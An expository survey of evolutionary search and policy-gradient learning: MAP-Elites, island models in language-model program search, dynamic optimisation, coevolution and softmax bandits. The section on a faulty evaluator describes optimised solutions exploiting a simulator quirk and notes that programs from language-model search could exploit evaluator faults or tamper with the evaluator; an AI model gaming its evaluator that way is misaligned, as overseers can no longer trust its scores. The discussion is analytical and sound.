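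In their first experiment, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to recognise patterns on an artificial retina of eight pixels. They placed the networks on a grid of 512 × 512 cells according to connection cost and modularity, the degree to which a network divides into separate parts. They compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and a version of novelty search with local competition, over 20 runs each. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid, and with better solutions. It also found the best single network, even though only the ordinary algorithm concentrated on that goal. This may be because a network of one kind could serve as a step towards a much better network of another kind. In the family trees of the winning networks, most parents came from the same part of the grid as their children, but over many generations a lineage often crossed several distant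 regions.

In Mouret and Clune's second experiment, simulated soft robots had ten seconds to move as far as possible. MAP-Elites again covered far more of the grid, but its best robot was not significantly better than those of the ordinary algorithms. In the cells each method filled, MAP-Elites's solutions fell significantly further short of the best known ones than the other algorithms' solutions did. The grid had 128 × 128 cells, so MAP-Elites had to spread its evaluations over up to 16,384 kinds of robot, while the ordinary algorithms used the same number on a few. Only five to eight runs per method had finished, and Mouret and Clune call all their data preliminary. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) still lists the large number of evaluations as a drawback of the method.

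### What the proofs cover

The advantage of separate cells can be quantified on bit strings. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) studies MAP-Elites on strings of length n, with one cell for each possible number of ones. Suppose the archive holds a string with i ones, and the cell for i − 1 is empty. The algorithm picks this string with probability at least 1/(n + 1) and flips exactly one of its ones, and no other bits, with probability at least i/(en). An empty cell accepts any string, whatever its score, so the expected wait to fill it is at most en(n + 1)/i steps. Adding up these waits, both towards fewer ones and towards more, gives an expected O(n² log n) steps to fill every cell.

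If fitness depends only on the number of ones, all the strings in a cell have the same score, so a full grid must contain the best string. This holds even for Trap, which is designed to lead hill climbers away from the optimum. It also holds for TwoMax, where the first and last cells are the two peaks. For 30 bits, the bound is about 20,000 evaluations to reach both peaks.

The guarantee depends on a grid that matches the problem. Bossek and Sudholt point out that swapping the meaning of zero and one in some positions invalidates the proof, even though the problem is otherwise unchanged. Merging cells can also slow the search. With two values per cell, the time to fill the grid on OneMax rises from the order of n² log n to n³. Each cell keeps the string with more ones, so reaching the next cell down requires flipping two ones to zeros at once.

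Qian and colleagues compare MAP-Elites with the (μ+1) EA from the previous case, giving the EA as many strings as MAP-Elites has cells. One of their problems is maximum coverage, where the task is to choose at most k sets that together contain as many elements as possible. MAP-Elites has one cell for each number of chosen sets, so it keeps the best small selections even though larger ones score higher. It can start from the empty selection and add one good set at a time. It reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage in an expected O(n²(log n + k)) steps. On one instance, the (μ+1) EA needs exponential expected time to get much above half of the best possible coverage.

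The second result is about the average time over all runs, and a typical run of the (μ+1) EA may do much better. The proof considers a run in which one of the random starting strings is already a poor local optimum, all the others break the size limit, and exact copies of that one string then fill the population. The proof guarantees only an exponentially small probability of this, but escaping takes so long that the average is still exponential.

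### Islands and archives in program search

Researchers have also applied these methods to computer programs, using a language model in place of random mutation. The model receives a stored program, often with other good ones, and writes a changed version. An automatic evaluator then runs and scores the new program. The best-known systems are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that the AlphaEvolve paper names MAP-Elites and island models as inspirations for the system's program database but gives no further details. Later open systems come with fuller descriptions of their databases.

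An island model splits a population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange solutions. *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for better document-retrieval algorithms, gives each island its own MAP-Elites grid. One axis is code length, and the other is edit distance, the number of text changes separating a program from the rest of the population. A new program stays on its parent's island and enters a cell only if the cell is empty or its score is strictly higher. At fixed intervals, the best programs on each island move to neighbouring islands, but no program moves twice. *RankEvolve* uses the grid on the grounds that always modifying the best program would soon stall the search.

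A grid preserves different kinds of program within an island, and separating the islands stops one successful lineage from taking over all of them at once. Designers choose separately how strongly a system favours its current best program. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes DeepEvolve, which spreads up to 25 programs over five islands and by default picks the island's best program as the next parent 70% of the time. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a language-model agent on each island can run its own experiments before it submits a program. It sees the island's grid, which has ten intervals per feature, and periodically receives top programs from neighbouring islands.

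Ablations, which remove one component to measure its contribution, support the use of a grid. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared two forms of MAP-Elites with a plain list of limited size, which accepts a program only if it beats the worst one there. This is essentially the (μ+1) EA's replacement rule. On its mathematical optimisation problems, the system improved on AlphaEvolve's results only with MAP-Elites. The best variant divided the feature space into irregular cells around a fixed number of centre points.

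*ParEVO* (2026), which evolves fast parallel code, credits its archive with leading to fast, correct programs where simpler versions of the system produced none that worked. This evidence is harder to interpret because the complete system also used a language model fine-tuned for the task, so its lead over versions with an untuned model can't be due to the archive alone.

Code length and edit distance are also crude measures of variety. Renaming variables or rearranging lines can put two versions of the same algorithm in different cells, much as the ban on duplicates still allowed distinct strings on one slope of TwoMax. A grid may therefore look full but contain only a few different algorithms.

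### A varied search with a faulty evaluator

In the maze, the proxy was wrong only on the way to the goal, and variety was enough to get past the error. Variety doesn't protect against an evaluator that overrates a bad solution, because the same evaluator determines which solution each cell keeps. For example, in the soft-robot experiment, Mouret and Clune noticed a narrow strip of unusually high scores in their grid, among robots that filled about 7% of the available space. All of these robots were upright sheets one block thick, and some quirk of the simulator let them move farther than thicker bodies. They found such designs in every map.

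The grid did make the fault easy to see. The strip stood out at once on the map, while Mouret and Clune estimate that discovering it with an ordinary algorithm might have taken hundreds or thousands of runs. The grid also limited the damage. The sheets could take over only the cells that matched their features, so the thicker robots kept theirs, whereas an ordinary algorithm that found the sheets might have returned nothing else.

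That containment depends on the features. The quirk affected robots of one particular thickness, and one axis of the grid happened to measure how much space a robot filled. A program that exploits a fault in its evaluator need not be unusually long or short, so its descendants could win cells all over the grid. Islands delay the spread, but migration then helps it, because the highest-scoring programs are the ones that migrate. In Sudholt's LOLZ example, migration rescued populations stuck on the wrong solution because the right solution had the highest score.

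*AgenticEvolve* limits its agents to fixed tools, runs their experiments in a fresh temporary directory, and has the evaluator score only one file. These restrictions make it harder to tamper with the evaluator, but they do not help if the evaluator rewards the wrong thing.

If someone later repairs the evaluator, the scores stored in the archive are out of date, and the system has to rerun the old programs to rescore them. Cells that the faulty score never affected still hold good alternatives, which can become parents at once. Because each cell keeps only one program, the other cells have lost their sound programs, and the search has to find them again from their neighbours.

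## Evolution when the fitness function moves

A genetic algorithm that has converged has no stored alternatives to return to. Dynamic optimisation is the study of fitness functions that change during a run, and many of its methods try to ensure that the population has enough variation to adapt after a change.

Cobb and Grefenstette (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms for Tracking Changing Environments*, observe that the usual genetic algorithm, with strong selection and little mutation, finds an optimum quickly but often can't redirect its search when the optimum moves. Their experiments used 100 strings of 32 bits, and the standard mutation rate was 0.001 per bit. At these settings, if all 100 strings are identical, crossover only reproduces them, and mutation alters about three children per generation, nearly always in a single bit. That is enough to reach the new optimum if fitness rises bit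 by bit towards it. But if the nearest better string differs in four particular bits and every string in between scores lower, only about one child in 10^12 gets all four flips, or one every ten billion generations.

A mutation rate of 0.1 shortens this wait to about 1,900 generations. It also leaves only 3.4% of children free of mutations, so the population keeps losing the good strings it has found.

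### Ways to keep or restore variety

The simplest response to a change is to restart. Yang (2008) points out that this throws away the current solutions, which are usually a useful starting point if the new problem resembles the old one. Triggered hypermutation, which Cobb studied in 1990, keeps the population and raises the mutation rate only when something seems to have gone wrong:

1. The algorithm averages the best scores of the last five generations.
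2. While this average holds up, the mutation rate stays at 0.001.
3. If the average falls, the algorithm switches to a much higher rate, the hypermutation rate, until performance recovers.

This does little harm when nothing changes, apart from occasional false alarms. However, the trigger responds only to a fall in the score. Suppose a population has converged on a bad solution that the fitness function overrates, and a correction then raises the score of the right solution without lowering that of the bad one. The average score stays the same, so the mutation rate does too.

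The random immigrants method, which Grefenstette studied in 1992, needs no trigger. In every generation, the algorithm replaces a fixed fraction of the population with random strings, whether or not the fitness function has changed. With a population of 100 and a replacement rate of 5%, it uses five evaluations per generation on random strings. These strings also tend to score far below the members of a converged population, so selection may remove them before their descendants can climb a new peak.

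Memory methods bring back old solutions. A simple version stores past winners, rescores them after a change and returns the best ones to the population. Another gives each candidate two bit strings and a dominance rule that determines which string's bit takes effect at each position. Selection does not act on the hidden bits, so they can preserve an earlier solution. Cobb and Grefenstette cite a 1987 study in which Goldberg and Smith used this method successfully on an optimum that alternated between two states, but say it is unclear how well it would work with many. Lewis, Hart and Ritchie tested several such algorithms in *A Comparison of Dominance Mechanisms and Simple Mutation on Non-stationary Problems* and concluded that the second string is not enough without some way to change dominance.

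When nothing changes, memory requires only storage and some rescoring, but it helps only if old conditions return. *Analysis of diversity mechanisms for optimisation in dynamic environments* (Oliveto and Zarges, 2015) describes diversity mechanisms as the more general remedy because they require very little knowledge of how the problem will change.

Running several populations at once is another way to stay prepared for change, but it divides the evaluations among them. Sudholt describes a function called Maze, whose optimum moves one bit per phase along a path from all ones to all zeros. During a phase, the new point on the path scores higher than the previous one in two steps out of three and lower in the third. A single lineage may therefore end the phase on the previous point. If it does, it loses the path at the next move, and the fitness function leads it back to all ones.

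If a lineage had a one-third chance of losing the path in each phase, it would get through 30 phases about once in 190,000 runs. Ten separate populations would all lose it in the same phase only about once in 59,000 phases. If those still on the path send copies to the others when the next phase starts, the group gets through all 30 phases about 99.95% of the time. The actual proof requires a number of populations proportional to log n and migration timed to match the changes. With badly timed migration, that many populations may still fail. Giving a single parent more children per step doesn't solve the problem, even with nearly n of them.

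### An experiment with moving hills

Cobb and Grefenstette compared triggered hypermutation and random immigrants with a genetic algorithm that had a higher mutation rate throughout. Each string encoded a position on a two-dimensional surface. The first surface had 14 hills, the second had 20 with more varied shapes, and both had a maximum height of 60. In some runs, all the hills slid across the first surface by 0.2 or 0.5 steps per generation. In others, only the highest hill moved, jumping to a random place every 20 generations. In a third set, the environment alternated between the two surfaces.

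After trying a range of settings, they repeated selected ones 35 times and compared the methods at their best settings for each kind of change:

| Environment | Constant mutation rate | Replacement rate for immigrants | Hypermutation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All hills slide | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Highest hill jumps every 20 generations | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
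| Surfaces alternate every 2 generations | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Surfaces alternate every 20 generations | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

On the sliding hills, constant mutation tracked the optimum better than immigrants did at any replacement rate tested. Hypermutation did as well as constant mutation when its rate was high enough. This makes sense because the new optimum was close to the old one, and mutants of good strings are more likely than random strings to land nearby. When only the highest hill jumped, the three methods performed about equally well, though hypermutation was less consistent. Immigrants did best on the alternating surfaces, with the smallest swings and the fastest recovery.

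No method performed best in every case, and the best settings varied widely. The best rate for hypermutation was 40 times higher when the hill jumped than when nothing changed. The comparison therefore assumes that the user knows in advance what kind of change to expect. Cobb and Grefenstette acknowledge that the constant high rate may be of limited use when the amount of change is unknown, because mutation has to match that amount.

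In simple cases, researchers can derive a mutation rate from theory. In *Genetic Algorithms in Time-Dependent Environments*, Ronnewinkel, Wilke and Martinetz calculated an approximate optimal rate for a moving "needle in the haystack", a landscape in which one string scores above all the others. Their analysis assumes an infinite population and no crossover.

### Why slower change can be harder

Frequent changes should make a problem harder, because they leave less time to find each new optimum. An early theorem supports this for the (1+1) EA, which keeps one string and replaces it with a mutated copy whenever the copy scores at least as well. The string has to match a target of n bits, and at each step one random bit of the target flips with probability p. According to *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020), Droste proved that the expected time to match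 the target is polynomial only if p is at most of order log(n)/n.

A rough calculation explains the limit. When the string is close to the target, about p new errors appear per step. With d bits wrong, the algorithm corrects one with probability about d/(en) per step, so d settles near enp. If p = 1/n, fewer than three bits are wrong on average, and the string is often exactly right. If p does not shrink as n grows, the number of wrong bits grows in proportion to n, and the string almost never matches the target.

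Rohlfshagen and colleagues designed the Balance function as a counterexample. The (1+1) EA succeeds on it when changes are frequent but usually needs exponential time when they are rare. Balance divides a string into two halves. Any string whose first half is all 1s is optimal and scores n³. Most other strings score n points for each leading 1 in the first half, plus one point for each 1 in the second half. Every τ generations, the rule for the second half switches between rewarding 1s and rewarding 0s.

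The function also contains two traps, which a string enters when its second half is nearly all ones or nearly all zeros. For n = 400, this means at least 175 ones or at most 25 ones out of 200. A trapped string with a single leading one scores n², or 160,000, which is more than any string outside the traps except an optimal one. Its score rises with each further leading one until only 20 zeros remain in the first half, when it drops to zero. To reach the optimum from a trap, a mutation has to flip more than 20 particular bits at once.

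Filling the second half with ones or zeros is much faster than collecting leading ones in order. If the rule changes rarely, the search follows the small reward for the second half into a trap before it has completed the first half. If the rule reverses every two generations, the second half stays near an even mix and the search completes the first half safely. A single string is then enough. Diversity matters when changes are rare, and Oliveto and Zarges tested which mechanisms help in that case:

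| Mechanism added to the (μ+1) EA | Population size | Generations between changes | Time to find the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | μ ≤ n^(1/2−ε) | τ > 20μn | at least n^Ω(√n) on average |
| No duplicate strings | μ ≤ n^(1/2−ε) | τ > 20μn | at least n^Ω(√n) on average |
| Deterministic crowding | at most polynomial in n | τ > 8eμn | exponential, almost certainly |
| No duplicate fitness values | μ > n − 2(√n − 1) | any | O(μn³), almost certainly |
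| Fitness sharing with crowding, one flip per mutation | μ = 2 | any | O(n²), with a probability of at least about one half |

The ranking on Balance is nearly the reverse of the ranking on TwoMax. Deterministic crowding was reliable on TwoMax because its lineages climbed independently, but on Balance each lineage enters a trap on its own. Oliveto and Zarges tested crowding on strings of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 bits, with three population sizes for each length, and only one of the 900 runs succeeded.

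Banning duplicate fitness values led to exponential time on TwoMax, but it works on Balance because it limits how many strings the traps can hold. The fitness of a trapped string depends only on its leading ones, so for n = 400 each trap can hold only 179 strings with different fitness values. A population of more than 362 has strings left over even when both traps are full, and these must make progress outside the traps. In the experiments, much smaller populations were enough.

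With fitness sharing, the outcome depends on the size of the scores. If the sum of the two strings' scores and the number of bits in which they differ exceeds 2n, the algorithm accepts a change in the second half only if it makes the strings less alike. The second halves then become opposites, and the differences present from the start keep both strings out of the traps. If the scores start too low, the algorithm follows the reward for the second half first, and both strings can get stuck in traps permanently. Adding n to every score leaves the ranking of the strings unchanged but makes failure exponentially unlikely. Even without this correction, nearly all of the 10,000 test runs at each string length succeeded, so the guaranteed success probability of one half is well below the observed rate.

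An ordinary (μ+1) EA also succeeded in most runs once μ was a large enough fraction of n, which is consistent with the theorem because it covers only small populations. These experiments used a version of Balance that never changes. The optimum doesn't move in the changing version either, because a first half of all ones is best in every period and only the reward for the second half reverses. The results therefore show how well each mechanism withstands a long-lasting misleading score, but not how well it follows a moving optimum.

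### When the evaluator evolves too

In competitive coevolution, the search itself changes the fitness function, whereas the hills in Cobb and Grefenstette's experiment moved independently of the population. A coevolving candidate's fitness depends on its results against opponents, which evolve to beat it. Cartlidge and Bullock's *Learning lessons from the common cold* gives the example of scoring a car design by its top speed or by how many races it wins against other evolving designs. Races are useful when an absolute measure is hard to define, but they make progress harder to see. A win rate of 50% is compatible with both sides improving, standing still or getting worse. A falling win rate need not mean that the candidates have become worse, so a trigger like the one for hypermutation would be unreliable.

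When external causes change the fitness function, the rate of change doesn't depend on the search, so a faster search may keep up. In coevolution, however, faster improvement by one side puts more pressure on the other to change.

Loss of gradient, or disengagement, occurs when one side wins every contest. Every member of that side then has a perfect score and every opponent has a score of zero, so selection cannot favor any individual over others on its side. Cartlidge and Bullock demonstrated this with a game in which the player with more ones wins. They evolved 25 "hosts", each with one string of 100 bits, against 25 "parasites", each with two such strings. A position counted for a parasite if either of its strings had a one there. A random parasite has about 75 ones and a random host about 50. The host's chance of winning is less than one in 10,000.

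Every string started as all zeros, and each player's fitness came from five games against random opponents. In the typical run shown, both populations improved quickly, but the parasites then won every game from about generation 75 to 450. This removed selection, so mutation returned both sides to the level of random strings. When the parasites had three strings each, this disengagement came within a generation or two and lasted for the rest of the run.

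Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy is reduced virulence, which gives a parasite its highest fitness when hosts win 25% of their games against it. A parasite that wins every game scores less, so selection keeps the contest close enough to distinguish better hosts from worse ones. With this rule, the populations stayed engaged in every run against three-string parasites, and both hosts and parasites reached higher levels. The evidence is mainly graphs that Cartlidge and Bullock picked by hand and call representative. The rule also requires control over how opponents are rewarded.

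Cycling can occur even when contests stay close. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) uses three simple number games to study how a population can seem to improve at each step and still return to where it began. One cause is intransitive superiority, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. This can happen in a game that gives each player two numbers and compares players only in the position where their numbers are closest, with the higher number winning. If A is (1, 9), B is (6, 8) and C is (3, 6), then A beats B by 9 to 8, B beats C by 8 to 6, and C beats A by 3 to 1.

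A population that always adopts whatever beats its current strategy goes from A to C to B and back to A. If true quality is the sum of the two numbers, it goes from 10 to 9 to 14 and back to 10. Each new strategy beats the previous one, but two of the three changes make the player worse. Watson and Pollack make the same distinction between performance as the players perceive it and performance by an external measure. They also report that having several dimensions of skill can by itself cause oscillation and failure. For example, if current opponents are weak in one skill, a population can win by specialising in it and lose its other skills because no opponent tests them.

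Coevolution can also settle on mediocre solutions without cycling. Two evenly matched populations each win about half their games, whether they are weak or strong. Candidates gain nothing by developing a skill their opponents never test, and opponents gain nothing by testing it until some candidate has it. Both populations can then stay where they are, even though an outside measure would show much room for improvement.

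A hall of fame addresses forgetting by storing the best players of earlier generations and testing new candidates against a sample of them as well as against current opponents. A specialist that beats only its contemporaries then loses points. The extra games require more evaluations, and many yield little information once the old players are easy to beat. After disengagement, weaker past players may give the losing side opponents it can beat, but they do not help rank members of the winning side.

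In the game with A, B and C, a hall of fame containing all three would give each of them one win, one loss and a draw against itself. Cycling through them would no longer look like improvement, but the scores still wouldn't show that B is best by the external measure.

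## A policy-gradient learner choosing among three options

A policy-gradient learner has only one policy, unlike an evolving population, whose members can hold different solutions. The learner shifts its policy's probabilities in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The simplest problem it can face is a bandit, a one-step choice among options whose average rewards stay fixed.

The learner keeps a number θ(a) for each option, called its preference, and the softmax function turns the preferences into probabilities:

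π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(b).

Raising θ(a) slightly raises π(a) at the rate π(a)[1 − π(a)] and lowers every other probability π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the effect on the average reward r̄:

∂r̄/∂θ(a) = π(a) r(a) − π(a) Σ π(b) r(b) = π(a) [r(a) − r̄].

At each step, the learner adds this quantity, times a learning rate η, to each preference. This rule fell behind Hedge in the matching-pennies experiment because it adjusts rare options slowly.

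### A first step away from the best option

Suppose the learner nearly always chooses a good option and rarely chooses the best one or a bad one. Its average reward is 0.794.

| Option | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Change in preference (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.006 | +0.00588 |
| Best | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.206 | +0.00206 |
| Bad | 0.01 | 0 | −0.794 | −0.00794 |

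The best option exceeds the average reward by far more than the good option does, but the good option is 98 times as probable, so its preference rises almost three times as fast. The probability of the best option therefore falls. The average reward still rises because the learner also chooses the bad option less often. The gradients are exact, so sampling error does not cause the fall in the best option's probability.

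With a learning rate of 0.4, the best option's probability falls for about 250 steps, to just under 0.009. It then rises, reaching one half at about step 1,500. Hedge would make the best option as probable as the good one in about 57 steps.

The bad option causes the detour. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, gives a formula for how the best option's preference changes relative to that of another option a:

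η {π(a) Δ(a) + [π(best) − π(a)] R},

where Δ(a) is the difference between their rewards and R is the best reward minus the current average. For the good option this is 0.98 × 0.2 − 0.97 × 0.206, or −0.00382 at η = 1. With only two options the expression is always positive, so the best option gains at every step. A third, much worse option lowers the average and makes the good option look better than it is.

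### Plateaus with exact gradients

The learner in the example does recover. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner following the exact softmax gradient always reaches the best option eventually. With a learning rate of 0.4, its average reward after t steps is within 1/(c²t) of the best, where c is the lowest probability the best option has during the run. The paper also proves that for learning rates up to 1, this shortfall cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t.

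In the three-option example, c is about 0.0088, so the bound is roughly 13,000/t. This guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 only after 1.3 million steps, although the learner gets there after about 1,650. But the delay depends heavily on the starting point. Mei and colleagues ran the algorithm with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it was close to the best policy after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, it needed more than 7,000 steps to get away from the second-best option.

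For three options, the paper also gives a threshold after which the best option's probability can only increase. The required ratio of its probability to the worst option's is the reward gap between second-best and worst, divided by twice the gap between best and second-best. In the example this is 0.8/0.4, or 2. If the second-best option scored 0.98 instead of 0.8, the ratio would be 24.5.

A learner that starts with equal probabilities avoids the detour because the best option's probability rises from the first step. The trap occurs only if the policy has already narrowed, for instance because it was trained on a faulty score that overrated the good option. The longer it trained on that score, the smaller c is.

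Convergence can take far longer when a task requires several decisions in sequence. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs tasks in which the number of gradient steps needed is at least the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with the effective planning horizon. The paper assumes exact gradients and a benign starting policy, so neither noise nor a bad start explains the delay.

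### Early commitment when rewards are sampled

A learner usually has no access to the average rewards, so it updates its preferences after each draw. When it draws option a and receives reward r, it changes the preference for a by η[1 − π(a)](r − b) and the preference for every other option c by −ηπ(c)(r − b). The baseline b does not alter the average update, so researchers have usually chosen it to reduce the variance of the updates.

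*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the baseline can also determine which policy learning converges to. Most of its results concern the natural policy gradient, which adds α(r − b)/π(a) to the preference of the drawn option, where α is the step size. Dividing by π(a) cancels the factor that slows the ordinary gradient. The method therefore follows the same path as Hedge when gradients are exact, but it can commit to the wrong option when they are estimated from samples.

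Suppose there are two options with rewards of 1 and 0, and the baseline is −1. When the learner draws the worse option, the reward minus the baseline is 0 − (−1) = 1, so its preference for that option increases. With a step size of 1 and even starting odds, the better option's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.12 after one such draw, to 0.04 after two and to 0.015 after three. The learner has about a 41% chance of never drawing the better option. Chung and colleagues ran this bandit 100 times at each of three other step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the worse option, in order from the smallest step size to the largest.

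This baseline also produces noisy updates. To rule out noise as the cause, an experiment with three options, worth 1, 0.7 and 0, compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the one with the least variance. Variance is symmetric around that point, so both gave equally noisy updates. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best option. With the lower one, the policies narrowed quickly and some settled on the option worth 0.7. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also settled there.

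The learner makes an option more likely when its reward is above the baseline and less likely when it is below. With a low baseline, the learner reinforces nearly every draw, so it repeats whatever it drew first. A high baseline pushes it towards other options, because most draws make the chosen option less likely. With a baseline of 0.85 in this bandit, only the best option's reward is above the baseline, and every draw makes the best option more likely. Chung and colleagues prove that a baseline between the two highest rewards leads to the best option with certainty, despite its larger variance. But setting it there requires knowing roughly what the best options are worth.

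A more practical baseline is the policy's current average reward. With it, every run in the same bandit reached the best option, though sometimes slowly. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this baseline can make the sampled natural gradient reach the optimum, and suggests that it may help more by making the policy commit less strongly than by reducing variance.

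The effect also appeared in a task with many steps. Chung and colleagues placed an agent in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the adjacent rooms and a goal worth 1 in the farthest. Over 50 runs per setting, policies trained with lower baselines lost entropy faster and got stuck more often. When the baseline was set 1 below the minimum-variance value, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal in time. Agents with higher baselines earned more reward but did not quite converge.

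The learner can also draw options from a separate distribution that gives every option some chance of being drawn, and reweight the results so that the average update stays correct. Chung and colleagues prove that any bounded baseline then works if the smallest sampling probability falls more slowly than 1/√t. The guarantee covers bandits with a single best option, and it requires the learner to keep drawing options it considers worse.

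### When sampled gradients still reach the optimum

The ordinary softmax gradient converges on one option more slowly than the natural gradient. If the learner kept drawing the same option a, the factor 1 − π(a) would shrink its updates as π(a) approached one. The combined probability of the other options would then fall no faster than in proportion to 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the learner is certain to draw another option eventually. In the two-option natural gradient example, the better option's probability soon falls by a factor of almost three per draw. Those probabilities have a finite sum, so the learner may never draw the better option.

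*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to prove convergence at a rate of 1/t with a constant learning rate. It also shows that the noise shrinks whenever progress slows, so the learning rate need not decrease. The proof requires a very small learning rate, but *Small steps no more* (2025) proves eventual convergence for any constant learning rate, provided that no two options have the same average reward.

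Eventual convergence can take too long to be useful. *Small steps no more* tested four options with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, for which the earlier proof would have required a learning rate below about 0.00007. At rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. After a million steps, one run in ten was still far from the best reward at a rate of 100, and three in ten were at a rate of 1,000. The successful runs at these high rates ended closer to the optimum than those at low rates. Large steps therefore help late in training, but they make an early mistake harder to undo.

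Lattimore explains how such a mistake arises when two options are nearly equal and many others are much worse. While the learner discards the bad options, its preferences for the two best options both rise. If one preference gets slightly ahead by chance, the factor π(a) makes it rise faster. By the time the bad options are gone, the learner has in effect chosen between the two best at random. To avoid this, the learning rate must be at most on the order of Δ², where Δ is the difference between the two best options. For a difference of 0.002, which Lattimore used in simulations, that is on the order of four in a million. At higher rates, regret can grow in proportion to the length of the run.

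With two options, a rate slightly below Δ is enough. The lower bound for many options applies to a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm, but simulations of the step-by-step version showed the same behaviour. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves that a similarly small learning rate is sufficient in the step-by-step version and calls the requirement disappointing. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) also finds that, in continuous time, any constant rate eventually leads to the best option, but its proof of low regret needs a small rate.

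### What an entropy bonus changes and costs

An entropy bonus adds τH(π) to the average reward, where H is the policy entropy and τ sets the strength of the bonus. The learner then behaves as if each option's reward were r(a) − τ ln π(a). With τ = 0.1, an option with a probability of 1% gains 0.46, while one with a probability of 98% gains only 0.002. The bonus changes both the first step in the three-option example and the policy at which learning ends:

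| τ | First change in the best option's preference relative to the good one's (η = 1) | Final probability of good, best and bad | Final average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0038 | 0, 1, 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.03 | +0.0002 | 0.001, 0.999, almost 0 | 0.9997 |
| 0.1 | +0.0097 | 0.119, 0.881, 0.00004 | 0.976 |
| 1 | +0.131 | 0.374, 0.457, 0.168 | 0.757 |

A bonus of 0.03 is just enough to make the learner move in the right direction from the start, and it barely reduces its final performance. A bonus of 1 makes the learner end up performing worse than it did at the start. The useful range depends on how much the rewards differ. If the two leading options were only 0.02 apart, a bonus of 0.03 would leave the second-best option with about a third of the probability.

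The final policy gives each option a probability proportional to exp[r(a)/τ]. Mei and colleagues (2020) prove that the exact gradient approaches this policy exponentially fast, whereas without a bonus the shortfall shrinks only like 1/t. To remove the remaining bias, they suggest turning the bonus off after a first stage or reducing it gradually. The first stage may take a number of steps that grows like exp(1/τ), and they have only partial results for reducing the bonus gradually.

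Researchers disagree about why the bonus helps. Many say it encourages exploration, but Mei and colleagues point out that it ignores what the learner is still uncertain about. It rewards trying a rarely chosen option that the learner already knows to be bad as much as an equally rare one that might be good. Mei and colleagues attribute the benefit to easier optimisation, since the bonus speeds up learning even when the learner knows the exact gradient. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) cites earlier work suggesting that the bonus smooths the objective and so allows larger learning rates.

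The bonus also helps when the reward later changes. In the two-solution example, where the scores were 1.0 and 0.8, a bonus of 0.03 would keep the lower-scoring solution at about 0.13%, however long the wrong score lasted. After the swap, a learner drawing eight samples a step would wait about 100 steps on average to see that solution, instead of 2,750. A KL penalty has a similar effect, but it pulls the learner towards the reference policy instead of towards equal probabilities.

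### Concentration without a failure of exploration

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that diversity collapse follows from maximising the average reward, even if the learner explores perfectly. They consider a softmax policy over final outcomes that follows the exact gradient in very small steps. The log ratio of the probabilities of outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

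p(i) A(i) − p(j) A(j),

where A is the outcome's advantage. If this rate stays constant, the log ratio changes linearly with time, and the odds between the two outcomes change exponentially.

According to the paper's abstract, the log ratio changes linearly in the difference between the two rewards. This is exact for Hedge but a simplification for the softmax gradient, where the rate also depends on the probabilities. In the three-option example, the log ratio of the best option to the good one falls for the first 250 steps and then rises, although the rewards never change.

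The formula shows how one of two equally good outcomes can crowd out the other. Take probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The two good outcomes have the same advantage, 0.2, but at a learning rate of 1 the first step raises their preferences by 0.10 and 0.06, because one is more common. Following the equations for 10,000 steps brings the probability of the less common one below 3%. It keeps falling towards zero, but in proportion to 1/√t after t steps, which is much slower than exponential decay. If all three outcomes had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would not change.

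Sinha and colleagues propose inverse-probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The change in an outcome's preference becomes r(i) − p(i) Σ r(k), and the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the three-option example, the best option starts to gain probability at once. The policy ends up choosing the good option 44% of the time, the best 56% and the bad one never, for an average reward of 0.91. The method suits tasks with many equally good answers, but it gives up reward when one answer is better than the rest. The final probabilities also depend on the zero point of the reward scale, so adding 1 to every reward would give the bad option 21%.

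The experiments added the scaling to GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which draws a group of answers and compares each one's reward with the group's average. An outcome's share of the group is used to estimate its probability. If seven of eight answers give outcome A and one gives B, and both outcomes earn a reward of 1, the scaled rewards are 1.14 for each A and 8 for B.

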